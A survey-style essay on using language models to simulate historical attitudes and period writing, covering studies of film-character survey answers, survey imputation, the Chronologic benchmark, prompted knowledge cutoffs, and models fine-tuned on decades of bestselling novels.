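Chi, Jamalova and colleagues (2026) report an exaggerated gap of this kind between men and women in *Narrative Sharpens Gender Gaps*. Their respondents are film characters. They took the scripts of 160 US films released between 1990 and 2019 and collected the dialogue and actions of 734 leading characters, 484 of them male and 250 female. For each character, a language model wrote fifteen short observations, five each in the role of a psychologist, a linguist and a sociologist. GPT-5-mini then received these notes with the character's name, age and time period,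 and predicted how the character would respond to three statements from the World Values Survey:

- When jobs are scarce, men should have more right to a job than women.
- On the whole, men make better political leaders than women do.
- A university education is more important for a boy than for a girl.

Simulated women rejected all three statements more strongly than simulated men did. Chi and colleagues compared this with the answers of real Americans from the same three decades, among whom the gap between men and women was modest and fairly stable. They don't report the size of either gap, but their test statistics imply that the simulated men and women differed by roughly 0.9 to 1.2 standard deviations, assuming a similar spread in both groups. That is a large difference, but it would look smaller in points on the answer scale if the simulated answers varied as little as GPT-3.5's did.

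A wide gap doesn't show whether the characters were more traditional overall. On a five-point scale, their average was more egalitarian than the public's by 0.77 points on political leadership and 1.21 points on university education. On jobs, their average was 1.57 points higher, but Chi and colleagues don't explain whether a higher score on that item is more traditional. Coding the two sets of answers differently could also produce such a reversal.

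Chi and colleagues attribute the wide gap to storytelling, because scripts often set egalitarian heroes against characters whose views the story condemns. The gap could also come from GPT-5-mini's assumptions about men and women, and they note that they have not separated the two explanations. Their prompts did not tell the model to answer as a man or a woman, and they take this as evidence that the differences come from the characters' behaviour, although a name such as "Susan" also reveals a character's gender.

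The study is even weaker evidence about the effect of a year. The time period in each prompt was the film's release year, so a character in a 1998 film about the Second World War counted as someone from 1998. Simulated attitudes showed no reliable trend and fluctuated more between decades than real attitudes did. Each decade also had different films and characters, and Chi and colleagues never gave the same character two different years.

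### Learning the year from survey answers

Past survey answers are an alternative to relying on what a model associates with a year. Jiang, Wei and Zhang (2026) combined the two in *Matching-LLM*. They paired US and Chinese respondents from the latest wave of the World Values Survey with demographically similar people from the previous wave. They then took a weighted average of the earlier person's real answer and GPT-4o's simulated one, with the real answer weighted at 23% for the United States and 31% for China.

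They tested the mixture of GPT-4o's predictions and people's answers from the previous wave on six questions about gender roles and family values that had not been used to set the weights. The mixture was closer to the real average than GPT-4o alone in 11 of 12 comparisons. For China, however, the previous wave's answers alone were closer than the mixture on all six questions.

In *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023, since revised), Kim and Lee trained a system on the General Social Survey, which asks Americans about their opinions. Their data cover 68,846 people and 3,699 questions from surveys between 1972 and 2021, with each question reduced to two possible answers.

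The paper describes the method as fine-tuning in a broad sense, but the language model itself, Alpaca-7B, does not change. It processes only the question, and a small added layer turns the result into a list of 50 numbers. Each respondent and each survey year also has a list of 50 numbers. The respondent and year lists start out random, and training adjusts them until the system predicts the recorded answers well. The system therefore represents 1990 as a set of numbers that summarises how people's answers that year differed from those in other years, and the language model never receives "1990" as text.

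To estimate opinion on a question in a year when the survey did not include it, the system predicts an answer for everyone who took part that year, based on their answers to other questions. It then computes a weighted average of these predictions to represent the whole population. Kim and Lee tested this by hiding answers that the survey had collected. In one test, they removed all the answers to a question from a single year, and in a harder one, they removed them from every year.

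| What was missing | Ranking score for individual answers | Correlation with real percentages | Estimates within 5 points of the real percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year of a question | 0.862 | above 0.98 | 73.6% |
| The question in all years | 0.701 | 0.68 | 17.5% |

The ranking score is the chance that the system rates a random person who agreed as more likely to agree than a random person who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5.

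Missing years are easier to predict when the survey asked the same question both before and after, as it had in about two thirds of the tests. The average error was then 3.4 percentage points, compared with 4.6 points for years before the first available answers. Fitting a simple curve to each question's past percentages, without a language model, worked about as well overall, but this requires at least two years of data, and 60% of the questions appear only once. For those questions, the system's average error was 5.1 points.

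The list of numbers for the year mattered surprisingly little. When Kim and Lee shuffled these lists between years, the ranking score for missing years fell only from 0.857 to 0.849, while shuffling the respondents' lists lowered it to 0.720. A likely reason is that each person answered in a single year, so someone's answers from 1974, for example, already give the system a lot of information about the 1970s.

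Kim and Lee used the system to estimate answers to a question about same-sex marriage back to 1972, although their data for it begin only in 2006. The estimates closely follow 16 polls by other organisations between 1992 and 2015, most of them from years when the General Social Survey did not ask the question. The comparison includes no polls from before 1992, so the estimates for the first twenty years remain unchecked.

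Kim and Lee also compared their system with prompted models, using data from 2018. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash received a person's demographics and, in some versions, ten of that person's other answers. Kim and Lee's system did better when a year was missing, with 72.3% of individual answers correct. For questions that the survey had never asked, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate, at 70.3% against 67.2%. Results from one recent year are not enough to tell how well prompting would work for 1975, when a model's present-day assumptions would presumably cause more errors. The trained system has no answers from 1955 to learn from, because the General Social Survey began in 1972.

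## Writing as an author of a given decade: the Chronologic benchmark

To test a model on 1880 or 1910, long before opinion surveys, researchers use a period-author prompt and compare the result with real texts.

For *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) started with passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. In the system prompt, they gave GPT-4o the year of publication and asked it to continue a passage in the same style for at least 200 words. One version of the prompt included a single example of period prose, and another included twenty.

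People are not good at dating short passages, so the researchers trained a small language model to estimate when a text was published. Its estimates for the real passages peaked in the early twentieth century, while those for GPT-4o's continuations peaked in the twenty-first. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of estimates, which is 0 for identical distributions and rises as they overlap less, was 0.310 with one example and 0.350 with twenty, so more examples didn't help. A much smaller model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 scored 0.006.

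Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a small set of examples, worked far better on this test. After training on about two thousand passages from the period, GPT-4o-mini's divergence fell to 0.002. But a program that only estimates dates can miss a lot, so the researchers also used human readers. They picked 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as beriberi and places outside Europe. Writers then often blamed beriberi on a fungus, and they tended to describe places outside Europe with racial generalisations. The researchers wrote a question for each passage and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini again, always testing it on questions it had not trained on.

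| Source of the answer | Experts rated it plausible for 1914 | Experts chose it as the real passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 80% | 30% |
| Real text, 1905–1914 | not rated | 56% |

Three experts rated the plausibility of answers one at a time. They found this hard and often had to look things up. One difficulty was deciding how ethnocentric an answer had to be to pass for 1914, which a study of past norms needs to know. The ratings also did not account for giveaways such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which appeared in up to 20% of answers, depending on the model.

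In the second test, new experts saw four answers to the same question and tried to pick the real one. They chose the real passage 83 times and the fine-tuned model's answer 45 times. If they had been unable to tell the two apart, they would have chosen each about equally often.

Wilkens (2026) argues in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* that expert opinion is not enough to establish whether a model is faithful to a period, and that comparison with surviving texts is unavoidable.

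### A question with an author attached

Chronologic, a benchmark from September 2026, is built on such comparisons. Underwood and colleagues drew its 866 questions from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Each question comes with a description of the context. For simple factual questions, this may be just a date and a nationality. For others, it includes the author's occupation or background and the kind of book.

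In 359 questions, the model receives a passage from a period text and fills in a missing sentence or phrase. Another 234 test knowledge and reasoning, including whether the model declines to answer when nobody at the time could have known the answer. The remaining 273, the generation questions, ask for a short passage or a line of dialogue for a character in a novel. Social norms matter most in these, because the model has to work out, for example, how a young person in a novel of the time would speak to a parent.

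One generation question asks how *The Theosophical Forum*, a New York religious periodical, might have explained in 1903 what can be affirmed about the fate of the soul after death. A rejected answer states the doctrine correctly but begins "According to Theosophical doctrine", which a believer writing for other believers would have had little reason to add.

### How a free answer gets a score

Exact matching would not work for the question about Macaulay and Western education in India. The target is an answer close to what the nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have written in 1922, and Basu could have made his point in many ways. The benchmark therefore measures how well an answer compares with other answers.

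Some of these are real passages from the right source. The others are *distractors*, which are tempting wrong answers. For the Macaulay question, one distractor comes from the colonial commission's 1882 report, which is authentic period prose but has the wrong point of view. A model makes the same mistake if it praises Macaulay in well-written, old-fashioned English.

The scoring has four steps:

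1. A judge, Claude Sonnet 5, compares every pair of reference answers and picks the one that better fits the context. It works from a list of reasons for rejecting an answer, and repeats each comparison with the order reversed.
2. A Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings, turns the wins and losses into a strength *θ* for each reference. The chance that answer *i* beats answer *j* is 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *θⱼ*)).
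3. The model's own answer goes through the same comparisons against all the references and receives a strength too.
4. The benchmark subtracts the average strength of the real passages and converts the difference into a score between 0 and 1. A difference of zero gives 0.90.

Underwood and colleagues publish the numbers for a different question, in which a US Army engineer in 1861 discusses whether rifled guns will replace large smooth-bore ones. The two real passages have strengths of 4.33 and 1.40, an average of about 2.87. GPT-4o's answer beat the two weakest distractors but lost to the other two. Its strength was −1.65, which is 4.52 below that average and gives a score of 0.16. The answer probably lost partly because it presupposed that rifled guns would replace smooth-bore ones.

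All the generation questions use this method, while 520 simpler questions use a single pass-or-fail comparison. To check the judge, six people ranked 90 pairs of answers, many of them deliberately chosen as close calls. They agreed with each other 66.7% of the time and with the automatic ranking 68.9% of the time. From these rankings, the researchers estimate that readers will prefer a model's answer about 55% of the time if it scores 10 points higher than another model on generation. Differences below 11 points are not statistically significant.

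The benchmark scores style separately. For *date fidelity*, a trained classifier estimates the date of each answer, and the benchmark compares the classifier's errors with those it makes on real passages of similar date and length. A model scores 100 if its answers look no different from the real passages. A second classifier estimates whether a human wrote the text, but the researchers advise against giving this score much weight because fine-tuning raises it easily.

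### Period style improved faster than historical fit

| Model | Missing text | Generation | Knowledge | Date fidelity | Average date error, years | Human authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 4.0 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 6.6 | 28.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 94.2 | −1.9 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.4, wrong descriptions | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 | 91.0 | −3.9 | 26.9 |
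| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 6.6 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8 | 60.9 | 98.2 | 76.7 | 14.9 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 2.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 | 79.1 | 5.7 |
| Talkie 1930, instruction-tuned | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Talkie 1930, base | 1.5 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 54.4 | 30.2 | 32.6 |
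| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.1 | 20.2 | 50.2 | 13.8 | 84.2 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.3 | 13.2 | 25.5 | 4.8 | 105.2 | 3.7 |

A positive date error means the answers look too modern. GPT-4o's answers looked 79 years too modern on average, which fits the 2025 results. GPT-6 Astra's were off by only 4 years, so the earlier finding that prompting doesn't produce period style no longer holds for the best models.

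Generation scores also rose, from 26.0 for GPT-4o to 71.7 for GPT-5.6, the highest of any model. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.3 points lower, which is not a meaningful difference given the 11-point margin, and Gemini 3.7 Flash is also just within that margin. Real passages average 90 by design, so the best models score about 18 points lower.

A model can get the decade's style right and its attitudes wrong because people who disagreed wrote the same kind of English. Basu's nationalist history and a British official's memoir from 1922 would share much of their vocabulary and sentence structure. A classifier can therefore learn to date texts without learning which of the two authors admired Macaulay.

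Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 340 examples raised its date fidelity from 65.8 to 98.9. But its generation score rose by less than 10 points, within the margin of error, and its score for filling in missing text dropped from 65.6 to 38.9.

But style also carries meaning. An 1888 medical textbook calls the ventricular stroke the "real cause" of blood flow, and Underwood and colleagues compare this with a modern model's phrase, "primary driver". Only the old phrase implies a single cause. Small differences like this could matter in moral writing too, for example between calling something a sin and calling it a harmful choice.

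*TimeCapsule* (2026) compares models that write as Victorians to costume drama, in which the style is historical but the characters and their worldview are shaped by modern assumptions. The historian Benjamin Breen has a similar complaint about models that play Abraham Lincoln. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, he writes that "underneath the top hat it remains a 2026 chatbot". The generation scores suggest that models have improved in more than style, but they don't show how much of the remaining gap comes from modern assumptions.

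### What happened when the descriptions were wrong

A model could do well on Chronologic by writing generic old prose and ignoring the description of the author. To test this, Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same questions with the descriptions shuffled, so each question came with the wrong context. Its generation score fell from 68.0 to 54.3, a significant drop. Its score for missing text fell by 6 points and its score for knowledge by 7.

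The description clearly affects the answer, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the year, because a shuffled description can change the date, nationality, occupation and genre at once. To measure that effect, researchers would have to keep "an Indian nationalist historian" and change only the year, from 1922 to 1882.

GPT-5.4 with the wrong descriptions also scored higher than GPT-4.1 with the right ones (54.3 against 44.0). Part of the score must therefore come from general ability and from clues in the questions. The question about smooth-bore guns, for instance, mentions 15-inch guns "recently produced", which indicates the period.

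### When a larger shift is a worse one

Even the best models caricature old prose, with misplaced "thees" and overly pious women. Underwood and colleagues based this on reading the answers and did not count cases, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

Exaggerated piety would be easy to mistake for a successful result. Suppose women in real novels of the 1880s mention God in 20% of their speeches and women in present-day novels do so in 5% (both figures are invented). The real difference is then 15 points. If a model's rate rises from 5% to 45% when the prompt names 1885, the change is in the right direction and its size looks like strong evidence that the model has absorbed Victorian norms, but a model whose rate rose only to 15% would be much more accurate.

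In the World Values Survey experiment, models mostly made the opposite error, reproducing only half to two thirds of the change in countries that had moved steadily. This is consistent with the caricature in period prose, because estimating percentages for 2000 is a different task from inventing a character in 1885, and imitating a novelist gives a model many more chances to exaggerate. Researchers therefore can't apply one standard correction to every answer to a prompt that names a year.

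Similar errors appear when the prompt describes a social group rather than a period. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found that political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans and up to about 67% among simulated ones. Larger models were no better. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), which matched simulated respondents to 14,000 real Europeans, found that models can exaggerate or understate the differences between profiles. Wilkens cites a simulation of 101 "AI authors", each modelled on a real author, that reduced the differences among authors within the same group.

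CoMPosT, an older method, offers a way to separate a real shift from a caricature. *Shachi* (2025), a simulation framework that reproduces CoMPosT, describes two of the method's scores. One tests whether a simulated persona differs from the default one, and the other measures how much the simulation amplifies features linked to the persona and the topic. A study of past norms would need both kinds of measurement, along with period texts to show how strong those features really were.

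Models can often spot their own mistakes. Underwood and colleagues showed reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, one of their own weak answers next to the real passage. The models picked the real passage 71% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In an informal test, Claude Opus 5 correctly identified a fake sentence about sleeves, supposedly from an 1870s ladies' magazine. Its stated reason was that a real fashion writer would have named a fabric or a type of sleeve.

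Much of the caricature may therefore arise when models write, rather than from ignorance of the period. This resembles the gap between estimating how a group would answer a survey and answering as one of its members. Underwood and colleagues think more self-critical models could become convincing before models trained without modern text.

### Why another way of scoring changes the ranking

Chronologic also has a test that requires no writing. For models with publicly available weights, researchers can measure the probability a model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) in the real passage and in the distractors. The option with the highest average probability per token counts as the model's choice. The Brier score, for which lower is better, also accounts for the model's confidence.

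| Model | Generation | Missing text | Knowledge | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie 1930 13B, base | 24.9% | 39.5% | 44.0% | 0.1574 |
| Talkie 1930 13B, instruction-tuned | 23.8% | 37.4% | 25.1% | 0.1593 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 14.9% | 36.2% | 34.4% | 0.1601 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8.8% | 10.8% | 38.0% | 0.1607 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B, base | 8.0% | 12.6% | 37.1% | 0.1623 |
| Talkie web 13B, base | 13.6% | 18.2% | 34.1% | 0.1627 |
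| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.5% | 8.6% | 37.0% | 0.1628 |

Talkie 1930's base model, trained only on text from before 1931, comes first here but last when it has to write its own answers. It has learned which words usually follow which in old books, but not how to carry out a request with several conditions. Modern models have the opposite problem because their training makes modern phrasing more probable, so a distractor in present-day English can score higher than an authentic passage. Some do worse than random guessing on the longer answers.

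The two rankings also cover different models. The researchers could not easily measure these probabilities for closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, so nobody knows where those models would rank in the second table.

In research on norms, a good free answer shows that a model can produce at least one thing an author of 1885 might have written about marriage, but not whether most authors would have agreed with it. Probabilities could in principle show that. Underwood and colleagues suggest measuring how the probability of advice from a 1910 conduct book changes with the year, nationality and genre in the description. This might reveal a rule that was already out of date in fiction but still official in conduct books. They don't yet consider any of the models they tested good enough for the experiment.

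### Whose writing, and whose judgment

Two thirds of the questions come from 1881 to 1930. All of the questions share the elite bias of published writing, and *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that preservation and digitisation can add to this bias. A model could closely match published opinion on domestic service in 1890 and still fail to reproduce the servants' own views.

The judges are all Claude models, so the results exclude models from Anthropic, Claude's developer. A judge that applies present-day norms might also penalise an answer for being as prejudiced as the period was. Showing the judge real passages and human-written reasons for rejection should reduce this risk, but the published check against human readers doesn't report results for morally charged questions separately from results for topics such as artillery.

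The generation score has the same problem. It measures whether answers fit their context, and it combines answers about theology, fashion, coastal defence and family life. Two models with 71 points could portray a disobedient daughter very differently, and Chronologic has no separate score that would show the difference.

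## Asking a model to forget what came later

People judge a decision partly by what they expect it to lead to. A doctor who recommended a treatment in 1950 could weigh only the risks known then, so a model that condemns the treatment because of a 1965 trial is not giving a judgment from 1950. People who lived through a period can still answer questions about it, but *Time Machine Experiments* points out that what they learned afterwards may affect their judgments too.

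A prompted knowledge cutoff instructs a model to ignore later knowledge, but it can't delete that knowledge. A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that turn a prompt into an answer, and a prompt doesn't change them. It can only make some answers less likely. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model with a prompted cutoff of 2020 is asked whether El Salvador has adopted Bitcoin as legal tender. The model wrote that the country's legislature had voted for this on 9 June 2021, added that it had no information about events after 2020, and answered "No". This counts as a success because "No" was correct in 2020.

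### Facts, words and consequences

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* tests three kinds of forgetting:

- The *factual* set has 675 questions whose answers changed at some point. One asks whether women may compete in Olympic shooting events. The answer is yes today, but it should be no with a cutoff of 1956.
- The *semantic* set has 303 words that are new or have changed their meaning. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should be the sound of a clock and not a video platform.
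- The *counterfactual* set has 689 questions whose answers depend on a later event that the question doesn't mention. One asks the model to assume it is 2015 and say whether EU citizens will still be able to work freely in the UK in 2021. It should say yes, because the Brexit referendum took place in 2016.

The study used two versions of the instruction. One tells the model that its memory ends on 31 December of the year before the cutoff, and that it must assume it never learned anything later, however obvious it seems. The other lets the model think step by step internally but forbids it to use any later information, event or trend. Both ask for the answer without an explanation.

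On average, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o succeeded on about 82.5% of the factual questions, 70.0% of the semantic questions and only 19.2% of the counterfactual questions. For the factual and counterfactual sets, success means the instruction changed the model's answer.

The semantic score is more generous than it sounds. It measures how similar the model's definition is to the old meaning and to the new one, and counts any relative shift toward the old meaning as a success. Suppose a definition of "TikTok" has a similarity of 0.30 to the old meaning and 0.60 to the new one, so the old meaning's share is 0.30 / 0.90 = 0.33. If the instruction raises the first number to 0.32, the share becomes 0.32 / 0.92 = 0.35. The model has succeeded, even though it is still describing a video platform. (These similarities are invented.)

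The counterfactual questions are harder because they don't indicate what the model should ignore, whereas a question about who is president is directly about what changed. To answer the question about EU citizens, a model has to connect it with Brexit, recognize that the referendum came after the cutoff, reject its usual answer, and then work out what someone in 2015 would have expected. If it skips these steps, it answers no without mentioning any later event.

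Models trained to reason before answering did much better on this set. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70–72% of the counterfactual questions and OpenAI's o3 on 48–53%, compared with 13–20% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o.

### Recall-based prompts

Asai and colleagues tried to improve the instruction by having the model write one short sentence before its answer. With *Self-Recall*, the sentence states the cutoff and the restriction, for example that the model's knowledge ends in 2004. With *Question-Recall*, the sentence summarises the facts relevant to the question, with their years, or states that there are none from before the cutoff. They also combined the two in both orders.

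The table shows how often each model chose the correct answer for the cutoff on the counterfactual questions.

| Prompt | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff instruction only | 39.0% | 50.5% | 61.6% |
| With "Let's think step by step" | 32.6% | 25.1% | 61.2% |
| With Self-Recall | 53.2% | 64.6% | 68.4% |
| With Question-Recall | 43.6% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| Self-Recall, then Question-Recall | 58.6% | 66.4% | 70.2% |
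| Question-Recall, then Self-Recall | 50.2% | 59.7% | 71.2% |

Self-Recall followed by Question-Recall added 9 to 20 percentage points. It also raised the factual scores of Llama (from 68.1% to 80.3%) and GPT-4o (from 64.7% to 74.3%), but slightly lowered gpt-oss-120b's. The semantic scores rose by less than 5 points.

These percentages are not comparable with the earlier 19.2%. With the same basic instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer on 14% of the counterfactual questions in the first study, but avoided the present-day answer on 57% in the second. Asai and colleagues dropped every question that any of their models got wrong without a cutoff, which may explain part of the difference.

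Asking GPT-4o to think step by step halved its score. Asai and colleagues suspect that writing out the reasoning brings up later facts, which then determine the answer. One question was when YouTube launched its Partner Program, with a cutoff of 2005. The model's step-by-step answer stated that YouTube was founded in 2005 and the program followed in 2007, and it chose 2007. With Self-Recall, it chose "Never launched", the correct option. Someone in 2004 would not have heard of YouTube, so even the correct option would be a strange answer from them.

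### How far back the cutoff is

Asai and colleagues built the Multi-cutoff Historical Event Benchmark from 900 wars, battles and other events, 100 from each century since the thirteenth. They ran this test only on Llama-3.3-70B and kept only events that the model could date correctly without a cutoff. They then gave the model cutoffs ranging from the year of the event to nine years earlier and asked whether the event had ever occurred.

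| Prompt | Cutoff in the year of the event | 1 year earlier | 5 years earlier | 9 years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff instruction only | 67.3% | 69.7% | 72.3% | 74.9% |
| With "Let's think step by step" | 85.8% | 83.1% | 81.1% | 82.4% |
| With Self-Recall | 79.4% | 80.6% | 81.8% | 83.3% |
| With Question-Recall | 82.7% | 77.9% | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| Self-Recall, then Question-Recall | 91.0% | 91.0% | 89.0% | 89.2% |

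With the basic instruction, the model did somewhat better when the cutoff was further from the event. The combined prompt worked about equally well at every distance. But every cutoff came before the event, so the correct answer was always "No". A prompt that just made the model answer "No" more often would also have scored well, and questions about events before the cutoff would have revealed this. Nine years is also short compared with the time between 1950 and today.

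### Leaks that leave no trace

A model can also keep later events out of everything it writes and still use what it knows about them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models yes-or-no forecasting questions and told them to use nothing from after 1 January 2023. About 200 of the questions were settled before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, so the models had probably read the answers. About 276 others were settled after the latest cutoff. If the instruction worked, the models would predict the answers to both groups equally well.

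The instruction closed only 48% of the gap. Difficulty doesn't explain the rest, since human forecasters did about equally well on both groups. The instruction worked best for business questions, closing 91% of the gap, and worst for politics and geopolitics, closing 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events are harder to suppress. If so, a famous medical scandal might still affect a model's moral judgments more than an obscure one.

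About 98–99% of the models' written reasoning contained no reference to anything after the cutoff, yet the gap remained, and it was larger for the reasoning models (0.097 against 0.067 on the Brier score). The reasoning models did well on the counterfactual questions, but a model can pass the one about EU citizens by recalling Brexit and deliberately answering as if it had not happened. In forecasting, there is no obvious wrong answer to give on purpose, and any remaining hint of the outcome makes the prediction better than it should be.

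Models playing a character often deny knowing about things the character shouldn't know, but then answer questions about them. In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) had six models play 40 real and fictional characters. When asked directly, GPT-5.5 correctly denied knowing about things outside the character's time or world in 87% of cases, but it declined to answer factual multiple-choice questions about such things in only 45%. These figures combine modern concepts with people and characters from other worlds, and the models did better on the modern concepts.

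Newer models may be better at not using knowledge that a character lacks. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested models on scenes in which a character could not hear or understand a remark that was in the model's prompt. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 almost never used the remark when speaking as the character. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, changing the prompt's format raised use of the remark from 0 to 21 percentage points above the rate expected from guessing. The cutoff studies tested older models, the most recent being GPT-5.1, so their figures may understate how well current models can ignore later knowledge. Zhang's most reliable remedy was to leave the remark out of the prompt. That isn't possible for knowledge already in a model's weights, although developers can train a model without later text.

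### Facts and attitudes in a medical judgment

All of these studies measure facts, word meanings and events rather than moral attitudes, so applying their results to attitudes is an inference. Underwood and colleagues listed knowledge, assumptions, styles and norms separately when describing what a modern model might carry into the past, and an instruction could work for one of these but fail for another.

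Consider an invented case. In 1950, doctors commonly gave a certain sedative to pregnant women without explaining what it was, and in 1962 researchers found that it caused birth defects. A prompt tells the model to ignore everything from after 1950 and asks whether a doctor is right to give the sedative without asking the patient. The model might reply in several ways:

- "No, because it can harm the child." Nobody knew this in 1950, so a fact has leaked.
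- "No, because the patient has a right to decide for herself." This contains no later fact, but it may reflect a later attitude to consent.
- "Yes, but only in small doses until doctors have studied it for longer." A careful doctor could have written this in 1950. It could also be a disguised leak, like the forecasts with clean reasoning.

Asking the same question about sedatives that turned out to be safe would help separate these explanations. If the model recommends small doses only for the harmful drug, the 1962 finding has probably influenced the answer. If it requires consent for every drug, the objection doesn't depend on that finding.

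That still wouldn't prove that the attitude came from after 1950, because some people at the time surely thought patients should decide. Researchers would have to compare how often the model raises consent with how often doctors and patients raised it in writing from the period. If the model did so 80% of the time and the doctors and patients 10% of the time, for example, the model's attitudes would be too modern even if each answer, on its own, could date from 1950.

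*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) warns that later social values could leak into even a model meant to learn only from text written before 1913. Such values are hard to detect because researchers have to draw out specific answers and judge them one by one. Leaked facts are easier to find because they usually have a date.

The recall-based prompts would probably help more with the facts in this example than with the attitudes. Self-Recall might stop the model from mentioning birth defects, and Question-Recall would have it list what doctors knew about the sedative by 1950. Neither has the model consider how people then regarded a patient's consent. A prompt that did might work better, but Asai and colleagues did not test one, and they caution that their prompts can't guarantee true forgetting.

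### Knowing what to leave out

Information about later events may also be useful. To leave out the birth defects, a model needs to have learned that researchers discovered them in 1962, and the fact that Brexit changed the answer helps it respond well to the question about EU citizens. Historical novelists similarly know how events turned out but keep it from their characters.

Underwood and colleagues have moved toward this view. In 2025 they tentatively concluded that simulating the past reliably might require training on period text, but the Chronologic results made them more hopeful about self-critical modern models. To explain why later knowledge might help, they cite the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who argued that we understand the past by bringing it together with our own outlook and reflecting on the differences, rather than by reconstructing it free of later influence.

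This approach is most promising where a model can date the change. A model asked for a judgment from 1950 can exclude the 1962 finding by its date alone. Views about consent have no such date, so the model would need information about how common they were among doctors and patients in 1950. That information may come mostly from people who wrote about the period later.

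## When the period is trained in instead of prompted

Training a model on what people wrote at the time is a more direct way to teach it a period's norms than naming a year in the prompt. Developers can fine-tune a modern model on old books, which adds period text to everything it already knows, or build a historically bounded model, which is trained only on historical text. Either model can then express period attitudes without a date in the prompt.

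### Fine-tuning on seven decades of bestsellers

For *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025), Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues collected 593 bestselling novels from 1950 to 2019. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral 8x7B separately on each decade's novels, which produced 21 models.

To check that the training had worked, the researchers compared the names of people, places and organisations in the models' answers with those in the novels of the 1950s. Llama's overlap rose from 0.4% before fine-tuning to 23% afterwards. The model had clearly absorbed material from the books, but the overlap doesn't show that it fits the 1950s better than the 1960s.

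The stereotype test consists of 21 unfinished sentences, such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is". Each model completed each sentence 50 times, and GPT-4 recorded the gender, race, religion or type of couple in the answer. When the researchers checked 50 of GPT-4's classifications by hand, they found four mistakes.

The CEO was a man in 60% of the answers from Llama's 1950s model and a woman in 8%. For the 2010s model, the figures were 42% and 22%. Most of the other answers gave no clear gender. Among CEOs who were men or women, the share of women rose from 12% to 34%.

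The table compares the 1950s and 2010s versions of all three models.

| Answer | Llama 3 70B | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CEO is a woman | 8% → 22% | 20% → 22% | 14% → 30% |
| The CEO is a man | 60% → 42% | 60% → 42% | 70% → 46% |
| A woman looks after the house | 50% → 18% | 34% → 16% | 32% → 28% |
| A woman is engaged to a woman | 2% → 12% | 2% → 10% | 16% → 22% |
| A female coworker has a female partner | 74% → 74% | 50% → 40% | 50% → 72% |
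| The person who defaced a monument is Muslim | 22% → 48% | 22% → 32% | 38% → 42% |
| Volunteers who give food to the needy are Muslim | 16% → 42% | 48% → 36% | 18% → 50% |
| The brilliant mathematician is Black | 28% → 6% | 20% → 34% | 14% → 10% |

The main trends are only partly consistent across the three models, although Madhusudan and colleagues describe them as consistent. Male CEOs became less common in all three, but female CEOs hardly became more common in Gemini's answers, and the trends for Black mathematicians in Llama and Gemini went in opposite directions.

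Many of these changes are also small relative to the sample size. Each decade has 50 answers, so 8% is four answers and 22% is eleven. If the true rate is near 50%, chance can easily produce a difference of almost 20 points between two decades, although the margin is smaller for rare answers. The paper's significance tests don't address this, because they compare categories within a sentence, such as men and women, rather than decades. Llama's fall in female homemakers is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but chance could explain its increase in women engaged to women, from one answer to six.

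### What the unfinished sentences give away

Whether a same-sex couple appeared depended much more on the wording than on the decade. When completing "My friend is a woman, she just got engaged to", Llama's 1950s model named a woman in 2% of its answers. When a female coworker introduced "her partner" at an office party, the same model made the partner a woman 74% of the time, and so did the 2010s model.

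The word "partner" is probably the reason, because it is common today for someone in a same-sex couple, and the sentence also emphasizes the coworker's gender. A sentence can therefore suggest a period without naming a year. Other sentences mention a mass shooting or a friend who "identifies as gender-neutral", phrases that would be surprising in a bestseller from 1955.

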